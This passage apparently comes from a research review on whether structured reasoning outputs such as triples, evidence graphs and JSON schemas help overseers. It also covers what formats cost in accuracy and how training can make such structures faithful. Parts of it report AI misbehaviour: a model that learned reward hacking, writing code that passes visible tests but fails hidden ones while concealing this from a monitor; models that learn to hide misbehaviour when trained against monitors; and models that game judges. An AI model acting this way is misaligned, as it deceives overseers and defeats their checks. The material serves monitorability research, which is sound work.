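It also inherits the extractor's mistakes. If the extractor misses a real premise, the model's proper use of that premise counts as hidden dependence. Repeated statements cause a problem even with a perfect extractor. If a solution states twice that Natalia sold 24 clips in May, the total follows from either statement. The graph lists one of them, and the model may have relied on the other.

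### Committing first or extracting afterwards

Extraction can't lower the accuracy of an answer, because the model has already given it. An overseer can run several extractors on the same reasoning and examine the links they disagree about. She can also check the original text when a link looks odd. But she needs access to that text, which providers often withhold.

The greater risk is that the extractor changes the reasoning while converting it into a structure. Suppose a model skips a step and writes "Varga was born in Szeged, so the answer is Hungary". The extractor might add the missing link (Szeged, located in, Hungary), and the overseer would see a complete chain that the model never wrote. An extractor can also miss a link that the prose only implies, which makes sound reasoning look broken.

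With a committed structure, checkers don't have to guess which links the model meant to state, but those links may still be wrong or unused. Extracting links seems most reliable in mathematics, where a step often repeats the numbers it uses. It is harder in medicine, where a claim may depend on unstated knowledge. To learn which approach exposes more errors, researchers would need to give the same checkers both committed and extracted graphs for the same questions, including ones the model naturally gets wrong.

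Until then, an overseer who relies on extraction can ask the extractor to quote the exact words that support each node and link. In the Varga example, the extractor would have nothing to quote for the location of Szeged, so the overseer would know that the extractor had added that link itself.

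## What does committing to a structure cost in accuracy?

Asking for a little JSON doesn't measurably reduce accuracy in most recent closed models, but small open models lose several points. Long, detailed schemas can lower accuracy much more. Most of the loss goes away if the model reasons freely first and fills in the structure afterwards, but the structure then describes reasoning that has already finished.

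### Syntax and content

A model that has to write the Varga triples in JSON must get the syntax right, including the brackets, quotation marks and field names. It must also commit to content, naming Szeged and choosing the relation "born in", before it has finished reasoning. If the passage includes the withdrawn company brochure, a model that has to fill in Varga's birthplace first might enter Linz before it has considered the correction, and the schema may give it no field for retracting that answer.

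Format cost is accuracy with free-form output minus accuracy with a required format on the same task. It measures the combined effect of the two demands. It can be negative, as when GPT-4o did better on multi-hop questions after drawing a graph. Small models, however, did much worse on competition mathematics when they had to write executable graphs.

Committing to a structure early can reduce accuracy even when the prompt doesn't ask for a format. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that in free-form answers to logic puzzles, the open model Nemotron 3 Nano tended to fill in a table before working through the clues, and its early mistakes led to others. When the prompt asked for JSON with a field for reasoning, the model worked through the clues in order and scored about 8 points higher.

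### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding is the name for enforcing a format by blocking any token that would break it. At each step, it sets the probability of those tokens to zero and scales up the rest:

p_C(xₜ | x₍<t₎) = p(xₜ | x₍<t₎) × 1[xₜ is allowed] / Zₜ

Here xₜ is the next token, x₍<t₎ is the text so far, and Zₜ is the total probability the model gave to allowed tokens.

Suppose the schema allows only the relations "born in", "located in" and "founded", and each relation is one token. After "Ilse Varga", the model gives 60% to "associated with", 30% to "born in" and 10% to "founded". The schema excludes "associated with", so Zₜ is 0.4 and the other two rise to 75% and 25%. The triple will have a valid form, but if "associated with" had the highest probability because the passage was vague about her birthplace, the constraint has turned a cautious statement into a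 definite one.

The rule also checks only the next token at each step, so the model can produce a reply that it would rarely have produced without the rule, even though every token was allowed.

### Two-field schemas

The dispute over whether required formats reduce accuracy began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which reported a significant decline in reasoning when models had to answer in formats such as JSON and XML. Its schemas had only two fields, one for reasoning and one for the answer. The developer Will Kurt repeated the tests and found that structure improved the results. According to *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), Kurt blamed the original finding on prompts that weren't comparable between the structured and unstructured conditions.

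Yuan and colleagues then ran their own tests with matched prompts, again with two fields. They tested GPT-4o on eight reasoning datasets in JSON, XML and YAML (another data format), and reported that the format had no causal effect in 43 of 48 scenarios. But there were only 24 combinations of dataset and format. They counted each one twice, at a strict and a looser threshold for statistical significance. Three of the 24 showed an effect at one threshold or both:

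- JSON lowered accuracy at tracking shuffled objects from 99.2% to 96.5%.
- YAML raised accuracy at joining the last letters of words from 94.0% to 97.7%.
- YAML lowered accuracy on a coding task from 83.1% to 79.1%, which was significant only at the looser threshold.

With 24 tests, one or two would probably cross the stricter threshold by chance. But some tests could easily have missed a real effect. JSON raised accuracy on questions about computer operations from 25% to 33%, and even this increase wasn't statistically significant. Yuan and colleagues found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was consistently resistant to format effects and that smaller models were more sensitive to them.

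*The Format Tax* found a clearer cost in open models. Lee and colleagues tested ten models on 500 competition mathematics problems, 198 graduate-level science questions and 500 logic puzzles. They compared free-form answers with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, and most of the models had their reasoning modes off. The table gives each model's average free-form accuracy, then the change in points when the prompt requested a format and when constrained decoding also enforced it:

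| Model | Free-form | Requested | Enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
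| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

The last four are closed models, and the three newest of them lost no accuracy when the prompt merely requested a format. GPT-5.4 nano's large loss under enforcement came from formats other than JSON. When constrained decoding forced it to answer mathematics problems in XML, its accuracy fell by 59 points, and it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints".

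Scoring errors can make these accuracy losses look larger than they are. Lee and colleagues first used a program to extract the mathematics answers, but it missed many correct ones because of the markup around them. When they had a language model judge the answers instead, the average loss on mathematics fell from 10.1 points to 6.6.

### The prompt or the decoder

For the open models, Lee and colleagues attribute most of the accuracy loss to the prompt. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. They found a significant effect in 39 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of those the effect was already present when the prompt requested the format but nothing enforced it. They suspect that the request makes models write less. The structured response was shorter than the free-form one in about 71% of comparisons,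 and answers changed from right to wrong most often where the length changed most.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found the reverse on 200 school word problems:

| Model | Free-form | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Verma concludes that the decoder causes the loss of accuracy and that the loss varies by model. Most of the evidence for a large loss is Llama's 25-point drop, and Lee and colleagues tested no Llama models. Their averages also hide cases in which the decoder had a large effect. On mathematics in JSON, SmolLM3-3B lost about 12 points when the prompt only asked for the format and 23 when the decoder enforced it. Neither the prompt nor the decoder accounts for the loss in every case, so a developer has to test the particular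 model and schema.

Training may explain some of the variation. In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo tested 11 models and found that constrained decoding often helped base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, but often hurt instruction-tuned models on generation tasks.

### The case for constrained decoding

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that masking tokens can't lower accuracy if everything else stays the same. Suppose the model has finished its reasoning and is about to write its answer, and let Y* be the correct answer in the required format. Constrained decoding changes its probability to

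P_C(Y*) = P(Y*) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T) ≥ P(Y*)

where T is the number of tokens in the answer. Each Zₜ is at most 1, so the division can only raise the probability or leave it unchanged.

The proof is sound, but it applies only to constraints on the answer, once the reasoning is fixed. A schema for triples or an evidence graph constrains the reasoning itself, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that this could either raise or lower accuracy. When they forced answers to competition problems to begin with "Let's think step by step", three models improved slightly, but Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy fell from 62.2% to 55.6%.

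The proof and the experiments also count an answer as correct only if it is in the required format, which explains some very large gains. On school word problems in JSON, Llama 3 8B scored 42.1% without constraints and 71.8% with them. But the scoring program could read only 58.7% of the unconstrained replies, so about 72% of the readable ones were right. The constraint made more replies readable without improving the reasoning. Gemma 2 9B went from 0% to 86.7% on the same test, where almost none of its unconstrained replies had been readable. One common fault was wrapping the JSON in code-block marks, which many programs would accept.

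A different kind of constraint did correct some answers. In one task, the model has to join the last letters of four names, so Nguyen and colleagues required an answer of exactly four letters. In one response, the model listed a, a, d and y in its reasoning but answered "aaday". With the constraint, it answered "aady". The constraint raised Llama's score from 53.6% to 71.0% when the model reasoned in prose first. This kind of constraint works only if the developer knows something about the answer in advance, such as its length. For the Varga question, a developer could require the name of a country, which would rule out "Szeged" but not "Austria".

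### Longer schemas

A field labelled "reasoning" can hold free-form prose, so tests of two-field schemas provide little evidence about how much naming entities and links early lowers accuracy. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, tested a much more detailed schema. It required the model to restate the problem, list the known and unknown values, describe a strategy, write each step with its inputs, result and a check, and then verify the whole solution before answering. The instructions were 1,774 characters long, compared with 82 for a request to think step by step.

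Fan also wrote a prose version of these instructions, with the same headings but no required syntax. Comparing ordinary chain-of-thought with detailed prose gives an estimate of the cost of the extra content. Comparing detailed prose with JSON gives an estimate of the cost of syntax. These are the average scores on 100 of the hardest problems in a set of competition mathematics:

| Model | Chain-of-thought | Detailed prose | JSON |
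|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Producing the structure's content lowered accuracy by 8 to 9 points for both Haiku and GPT-4o mini. The JSON syntax appears to have lowered it by another 19 points for GPT-4o mini and 28 for Haiku, while neither had much effect on Sonnet. Fan's explanation is that writing valid JSON competes with reasoning, which reduces accuracy when a model has little spare capacity. Sonnet and Haiku were about equally accurate with chain-of-thought, but on problems both solved, Sonnet typically used 94 tokens and Haiku 665.

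Sonnet's immunity to the heavy schema is less certain than the table suggests. When Fan later repeated the heavy-schema test, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, down from 93% in the original batch, while its scores in the other rerun conditions stayed stable. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how the provider ran the model. Even if that is right, anyone using the model after the change would still lose accuracy with the heavy schema.

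The effect on accuracy depended on the subject. JSON raised Haiku's accuracy on multiple-choice law questions by 15 points, perhaps because the schema made it examine every option. It lowered accuracy by 13 points on physics, where each step builds on the one before.

Fan also tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 133 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its accuracy fell from 96.2% with chain-of-thought to 91.0% with JSON. It solved ten problems only with chain-of-thought and three only with JSON, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.092). Fan found a statistically significant difference after pooling these results with those on graduate-level science questions, but decided to pool them after seeing the results.

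The largest loss came from forced function calling, in which the model must reply with a request to a program and put its answer in a named field. GPT-4o mini's accuracy on the hard mathematics problems fell from 60% to 10%, and it usually sent the request without writing out any reasoning first. When the function was optional, the model rarely used it and scored 57%. The drop therefore probably came from the lack of reasoning rather than the syntax.

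### Why the results for Haiku 4.5 disagree

Lee and colleagues found that JSON slightly improved Haiku's accuracy on mathematics, while Fan found that it lowered it by 36 points. Fan's problems were harder on average, but difficulty can't be the main reason for the difference. On the same hard problems, Haiku scored 90.3% with a two-field schema like Lee and colleagues', and 86.0% with chain-of-thought in the same batch.

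Truncation explains most of the disagreement. Fan limited replies to 2,048 tokens, and 49% of Haiku's replies with the heavy schema reached that limit. When Fan raised the limit to the 8,192 tokens that Lee and colleagues allowed, Haiku's score with the heavy schema rose from 52.5% to 84.0%. That leaves a loss of 4.7 points, which may come from the longer schema.

With the larger token limit, Haiku scored 84.0% in JSON, higher than its 80.7% in detailed prose with the smaller limit. The prose replies may have reached the smaller limit too, and Fan didn't report a prose score with the larger one, so the 28-point figure isn't a reliable estimate of how much accuracy Haiku loses to JSON syntax. GPT-4o mini's scores are better evidence, since none of its JSON replies reached the limit and extra tokens raised its score only from 34% to 36%.

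A token limit can also distort a comparison in the other direction. Verma first measured Qwen3-8B's free-form accuracy at 27.2%, far below its usual score of about 92%, because the model's thinking mode was on and the limit cut off its reasoning before it reached an answer.

The newest models in these tests date from the first half of 2026. No published comparison appears to cover models released since then.

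### Reasoning first and formatting later

A model recovers most of the lost accuracy if it can reason before formatting its answer. Lee and colleagues had the open models answer in prose and then rewrite the answer in the required format in a second pass. This significantly improved accuracy over writing in the format directly in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in 2. When they instead turned on the models' thinking mode, accuracy improved in 43 comparisons and fell in 11.

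Nguyen and colleagues compared reasoning inside a JSON field with reasoning in prose followed by a short JSON answer. All of the scores below are with constrained decoding:

| Model | Word problems, JSON throughout | Word problems, prose first | Last letters, JSON throughout | Last letters, prose first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 71.8% | 77.8% | 2.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.4% | 75.8% | 9.8% | 65.2% |
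| Gemma 2 9B | 86.7% | 86.7% | 43.8% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 91.4% | 79.6% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.9% | 93.9% | 88.9% | 92.8% |

Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model in the table, wrote about 73 tokens on the last-letter task when it had to reason inside JSON and 157 when it could reason in prose first. It seems to have skipped much of the reasoning when restricted to JSON. The accuracy of larger Qwen models rose or fell by only a few points.

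Fan reports that having the models reason before filling in a schema recovered about 80% of Haiku's lost accuracy and 87% of GPT-4o mini's. But that schema was much shorter than the heavy one, so the order wasn't the only change. A fairer comparison is with a medium-length schema filled in without reasoning first, where Haiku scored 86.0% and GPT-4o mini scored 47.1%. With reasoning first, they scored 82.0% and 56.7%. These figures suggest that the order helped GPT-4o mini, while Haiku benefited mainly from the shorter schema, but they come from separate batches, and Fan warns against comparing scores across batches.

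The methods that preserve accuracy make the structure less useful to an overseer. In the two-pass method, the model answers before it writes any structure, so it does not commit to the structure at all. The structure then has the same weaknesses as a graph that a second model extracts from finished prose. With thinking mode on, the structure comes before the visible answer, but the model may have settled the question in its hidden reasoning. Lee and colleagues found that format-related words appeared in at most 3% of sentences in the thinking text, and that the text's length depended mostly on the question rather than the output format. These measures are crude, but they are consistent with the model solving the problem first and thinking about the structure later.

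The second pass may also do more than reformat. Several models scored higher after the second pass than on their original prose answers, and OLMo 3.1 32B gained 8 points on science questions. Faithful copying can't correct a wrong answer, so either the scoring program missed correct answers in the prose that became readable after formatting, or the model did some new reasoning in the second pass. If it did new reasoning, the structure would describe something other than the original prose. An overseer who uses this method should keep the prose and compare the two.

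A compromise is to alternate between free-text reasoning and structured commitments. *Prove What You Can* (2026) describes a system for logical inference whose schema is divided into goals, derivations and verdicts, each beginning with a free-text reasoning field. The model can think before each commitment without finishing the whole problem first. One version of the system scored within 0.1 points of chain-of-thought on one dataset and 0.4 to 1.4 points above it on the others. The chain-of-thought baseline also used a schema, with two fields, so the comparison suggests that the richer structure did little harm to accuracy. An overseer would see each piece of reasoning beside the commitment that follows it.

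These experiments scored final answers without testing whether those answers depended on the structure, so they show how much accuracy is lost by committing early but not how much the structure helps an overseer. It may help very little, since the models in Somov and colleagues' editing tests also wrote their structures straight away and often failed to follow the edits. To measure the trade-off, researchers would need to have the same model write the same triples once before free reasoning and once after, edit the triples in both cases, and record accuracy and how often the answer followed the edit.

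### Tokens, speed and variety

Reasoning in prose and formatting in a second pass roughly doubles the number of tokens and adds a second wait. Doing both in one reply avoids most of this overhead. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, enforcing a short JSON answer after free reasoning added fewer than 15 tokens.

Constrained decoding also takes some computation at every step. Verma found that, with eight requests running at once on current software, it slowed Qwen3-8B from 1,155 tokens per second to 908 and Llama 3.1 8B from 1,121 to 1,063. These losses are much smaller than the halving of speed that engineers used to expect on a busy system.

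A format can also make answers less varied. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) compares prose and data formats on requests with many good answers, such as "Name a tree". On average, models gave more predictable answers in data formats, although only six of the 44 changed significantly when considered individually. This could weaken methods that generate several structures and vote among them, since the candidates may repeat the same mistake.

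## Can training produce structures that are accurate and that the model uses?

Training can teach a model to write structures that fit their sources, and can also make its answers more accurate. It is much less certain that the trained model relies on those structures to reach its answers. Most of the training methods reward consistency and support, which a structure can have even if the model wrote it after settling on an answer. A few reward a measured effect on the answer, but researchers have mainly tried those on prose.

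### Four linked fields

In *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models to answer multi-hop questions from a set of documents, only some of which were relevant. Their method, CRAFT, has the model write four fields in order: a plan made of sub-questions, the numbers of the documents it will use, reasoning that cites those documents, and the answer. Other versions leave out the plan, the document list or both, and one asks for the answer alone.

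The model writes eight responses to each question, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. The full version has four rewards, each worth up to one point:

- **Format:** 1 if every field is present and in order.
- **Documents:** 1 if the list matches the documents that the dataset marks as necessary, 0.5 if it partly overlaps with them, and 0 otherwise.
- **Answer:** 1 for an exact match with a reference answer, ignoring details such as capitals and punctuation.
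- **Judge:** the share of four checks that the response passes, according to a larger language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B.

In one published example, the question asks for the average income in the home country of the person who created the series *MacGruder and Loud*. The untrained model planned to find the creator, the creator's nationality and the income, and it listed documents 7 and 13. It identified Aaron Spelling from document 7, confused him with Lorraine Crosby from document 13, and concluded that the creator was English. It then took an American figure from document 1 and answered "$59,039", which is correct. The response failed all four checks:

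| The judge's check | Why the response failed |
|---|---|
| The reasoning follows the plan | It identifies Spelling, then gives the creator's nationality as English |
| The reasoning cites only the listed documents | It cites document 1, which isn't on the list |
| The answer follows from the reasoning | An English creator doesn't lead to an American income |
| The cited documents support the claims | No cited document supports the claim that the creator was English |

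The trained model listed documents 9, 7 and 1, and it passed every check. It cited document 9 for Spelling creating the series, document 7 for Spelling being American, and document 1 for the American average. If those are the three documents the dataset marks as necessary, the trained response earns 4 points. The untrained response would earn 2.5 if it was well formed, because it would still get credit for its format, its partly correct list and its right answer.

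### Which models improved

For the reported results, the same judge gives each response a single pass or fail for overall consistency. Liu and colleagues call the pass rate "Faithfulness". These are the MuSiQue results for the full version, before and after training:

| Model size (parameters) | Exact match | Judged faithful | Followed the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.25% → 0.00% | 0.19% → 1.11% | 0% → 14.2% |
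| 1.5 billion | 0.91% → 26.87% | 5.13% → 28.35% | 0.2% → 92.1% |
| 3 billion | 12.03% → 41.44% | 24.28% → 58.69% | 17.3% → 94.9% |
| 7 billion | 35.83% → 53.13% | 58.47% → 83.87% | 90.9% → 97.7% |

Part of the two middle models' improvement probably came from learning the format. The 7B model already followed the format about nine times in ten, so its gain is better evidence of improved reasoning. Fine-tuning the 7B model on examples instead lowered its exact-match score to 31.01% and its judged faithfulness to 51.22%, so imitation was not enough to produce this gain.

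The smallest model scored at or near zero on all three datasets with every structured version. It scored 23.87% on MuSiQue when trained to write only an answer.

For the 7B model, training also reversed the format cost. Each cell gives exact match before and after training:

| Fields | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 35.8% → 53.1% | 56.5% → 64.1% | 57.9% → 78.2% |
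| No plan | 34.2% → 51.3% | 54.6% → 65.3% | 55.6% → 75.3% |
| No document list | 39.1% → 51.9% | 58.4% → 63.8% | 61.1% → 76.6% |
| Reasoning and answer | 38.4% → 48.0% | 60.1% → 62.6% | 60.8% → 75.6% |
| Answer only | 31.4% → 50.0% | 53.4% → 59.8% | 51.0% → 60.3% |

The version with only reasoning and an answer is the closest to free chain-of-thought. It beat the full structure by about three points on each dataset before training, but trailed it by 1.4 to 5.1 points afterwards. Some of the full structure's lead may come from the document reward, which gives the model extra information about which sources matter and isn't available in versions without a document list.

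Larger models may still score lower when they use the structure. The trained 7B model nearly matched DeepSeek-V3.2's 53.70% on MuSiQue when both used the full structure, but DeepSeek scored 58.51% when it wrote only an answer.

### What CRAFT's faithfulness score leaves out

CRAFT's score measures only whether the fields agree with one another and whether the documents support the reasoning. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and don't claim that the response reveals the model's hidden computation.

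A model that chose Hungary because of Varga's surname could pass all four checks and earn full marks. However, the document reward discourages some selective use of evidence. A response that relied on the withdrawn brochure could satisfy the judge, but it would lose points for its sources and its answer.

To test whether the trained model uses its chosen evidence, researchers could rewrite document 7 so that Spelling was Canadian, add a document with the average Canadian income, and check whether the answer changed to the Canadian figure. Liu and colleagues report no such test, so the rise from 58.47% to 83.87% could have happened without any change in how much the answer depends on the evidence.

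### Rewarding references and supported steps

In *ReFIne*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models to write labelled sections before solving problems, mostly in mathematics. The model restates the problem, lists the facts and makes a plan. It then reasons, answers, and rates its confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers first trained the models on about 8,000 example solutions, then used reinforcement learning with four equally weighted rewards: a correct answer, the right labels in the right order, references to the earlier sections, and confidence that matched the result.

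The reference reward is easy to earn, because a model gets a third of it for each of the words "understanding", "facts" and "plan" that appears in its reasoning. Claude Opus judged 92% to 98% of the resulting references relevant to the step where they appeared, so the models don't seem to have inserted the words at random.

Sun and colleagues tested disclosure by adding a line to the prompt that attributed the correct answer to a professor. They counted how often the model mentioned this hint when it had turned a wrong answer into a right one. ReFIne models mentioned it more often than models trained on plain reasoning in all 12 combinations of model size and dataset, by 4 to 47 percentage points. ReFIne models also gained more accuracy from the hints, so they may also have relied on them more.

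ReFIne tested whether the model uses the structures it writes. Sun and colleagues took solutions that had reached the right answer, multiplied every number in the first three sections by a random factor between 2 and 5, and had the model reason again. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, accuracy fell by 26.7 points for the 1.7B model and 4.4 for the 8B model. According to Sun and colleagues, the larger models often started with the false numbers, then reread the problem and corrected them.

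These figures don't show that training made the models depend more on the sections, because the researchers report no comparison with untrained models. Some answers would also have changed without any edit. The 1.7B model lost 50 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, but its normal accuracy there was only 25%, about the same as guessing among four options. Many of the right answers chosen for the test were probably lucky, and the model would often have missed those questions on a second attempt.

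ReFIne also lowered accuracy on hard problems. On the 2025 AIME competition, the 8B model scored 56.7%, compared with 68.3% for the model trained on plain reasoning.

*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewards individual steps. A verifier checks whether each step relies only on the evidence that the dataset marks as necessary. Training then reinforces only the supported steps in responses that score above their group's average, and penalises only the unsupported steps in responses that score below it. This keeps training from penalising sound steps for a mistake elsewhere or reinforcing irrelevant steps just because the answer was right.

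The reward for the answer depends on how the model performed before training. If it started with 60% correct answers and 30% false ones, the reward would be 0.3 for a correct answer, −0.6 for a false one, and 0 for wrongly declining to answer.

During training, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's steps that were supported rose from 51.4% to 82.5%. Models trained only on their final answers did not improve meaningfully. Across three datasets, FaithRL gave about as many correct answers as ordinary reinforcement learning (82.4% against 82.8%) but about half as many false ones (7.3% against 14.4%).

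Some of FaithRL's questions lack a necessary document, and the correct response is to decline to answer. If someone deleted the sentence giving Varga's birthplace, a model that guessed "Hungary" from the surname would lose points. This rewards the model for depending on the source, though not necessarily on the steps it writes. The main experiments don't edit those steps to see whether answers change. The method also needs a dataset with marked evidence, which few real tasks have.

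### Rewarding an effect on the answer

Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, use interventions to choose training examples. They replace one step of a model's prose reasoning with an irrelevant fact, let the model continue, and measure how much less likely its original answer becomes:

sᵢ = log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r⁽ⁱ⁾)

Here q is the question, a is the original answer, r is the original reasoning, and r⁽ⁱ⁾ is the reasoning after the change to step i. A score of 0 means the change made no difference. Swaroop and colleagues fine-tune the model on the text that follows the altered steps, giving more weight to examples with higher scores. They also train it on the correct answers to keep it accurate.

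On school word problems, Qwen3-8B's average score was 1.33 after this training, compared with 0.58 for a version trained only on final answers. These scores mean that replacing a step made the original answer about 3.8 times less likely after this training, compared with 1.8 times for the other version. Accuracy was 87%, compared with 90% for the version trained only on final answers. Models trained this way also scored higher on two other measures, one that kept the later steps fixed and one that cut the reasoning short.

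The comparison may make LIFT look better than it is, because training a model only on final answers could itself make it depend less on its reasoning. The claim that accuracy stayed comparable also doesn't hold in every case. Mistral-7B scored 41% on the word problems with LIFT and 50% without it.

LIFT may also discourage the useful habit of ignoring or correcting false steps. It discards low-scoring examples, which Swaroop and colleagues say are typically those where the model did one or the other. The remaining examples show reasoning that went wrong.

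Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward free chain-of-thought for carrying information about the output. For each prompt, they sample several pairs of reasoning and output, then measure how much more likely each output is after its own reasoning than after the group's reasoning on average:

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [log p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ p(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

Here x is the prompt, zᵢ and oᵢ are one pair of reasoning and output, |oᵢ| is the output's length, and n is the number of pairs. The reward is zero if the model would answer "Hungary" with the same probability after any of its sampled reasoning. Training concentrates on the least informative reasoning. A penalty for changing which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning discourages the model from developing a private code.

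The method made reasoning more informative in several models where it had become less so. One of these models had learned to write programs that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and to conceal this in its reasoning. Training with this method cut the share of such programs from 86.3% to 26.6%. A monitor reading the reasoning caught 37.4% of those that remained, compared with 1.4% before the training, while its false alarm rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding longer reasoning raised the monitor's catch rate only to 3.9%.

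Anwar and colleagues cut reasoning short to measure its influence on the output. They found that training had increased this influence in the programming task and in a customer-support task, but not on three safety benchmarks, even though monitors had become better at predicting whether the response would be safe. The researchers didn't test committed structures, and they leave open whether the gains would survive further training or deliberate attempts to evade a monitor.

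### Learning to satisfy the judge

A model trained to satisfy a judge may learn what the judge accepts without learning to reason better. In earlier work, training against a monitor sometimes taught models to hide misbehaviour rather than stop it.

CRAFT's smallest model shows that a judge can approve most responses from a model that fails at the task. After training on reasoning and an answer alone, the model followed the format 99.5% of the time, but none of its answers was an exact match. The judge still passed 85% to 92% of its responses, depending on the dataset, compared with 5% to 14% before training.

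For the 7B model, though, most of the improvement came from the rewards for format, documents and answers, which a program calculates. Without the judge's reward, the full version still reached 51.53% exact match and 81.96% judged faithfulness on MuSiQue. Adding the judge's reward raised each score by only about two points.

Fixed checks like these leave no judge for the model to persuade, but a model can still exploit a badly chosen rule, such as one that rewards the word "facts". Fixed checks also suit some tasks better than a judge does. Two human annotators found that 113 of 500 responses from the trained 7B model broke the rule about citing only listed documents. The judge had passed 33 of those 113, though a short program could do most of this check by comparing two lists of numbers.

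Tests that play no part in training can reveal whether a model has merely learned the judge's preferences. The same annotators found that the documents supported the reasoning in 78.4% of responses, close to the judge's 80.0%, which suggests that training had not badly inflated the judge's scores on MuSiQue. On news questions unlike the training data, the share of responses that the judge passed rose from 19.02% to 48.73%, but more than half still failed, and the judge was the same one used in training.

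The size of an effect can vary considerably with the judge. On hard competition problems, QwQ-32B rated the reasoning of ReFIne's 8B model above plain reasoning in 68% of comparisons. On the four main datasets, people preferred ReFIne's reasoning in 52.4% of comparisons and plain reasoning in 46.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Rewards based on interventions are harder to satisfy with reasoning that only looks good, because the answer has to respond to the intervention. But a model could still exploit them by stating its answer early and copying it from there, so that its reasoning predicts the output without explaining it. Anwar and colleagues checked for this by deleting copied answers from the reasoning, and the monitors' results hardly changed. Swaroop and colleagues warn that a model trained with LIFT could appear more faithful than it is, and they recommend independent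 checks in safety-critical settings.

Interventions are also time-consuming. Preparing LIFT's examples from 1,000 questions took about 24 hours for an 8B model, while training took about 10 minutes. CRAFT's judge added 22.6% to training time.

For committed structures, the closest attempts at this kind of reward are the preference training by Somov and colleagues, which did little to close the gap, and the graph-based reinforcement learning by Senatorov and colleagues, which needed an executor. For the Varga question, researchers could write two versions of the passage, one with Szeged as the birthplace and one with Linz, and reward the model only when both the triples and the answer changed to match. They could then edit the triples directly, which they had not done during training, to check whether the model had learned to use them or only to reread the passage.
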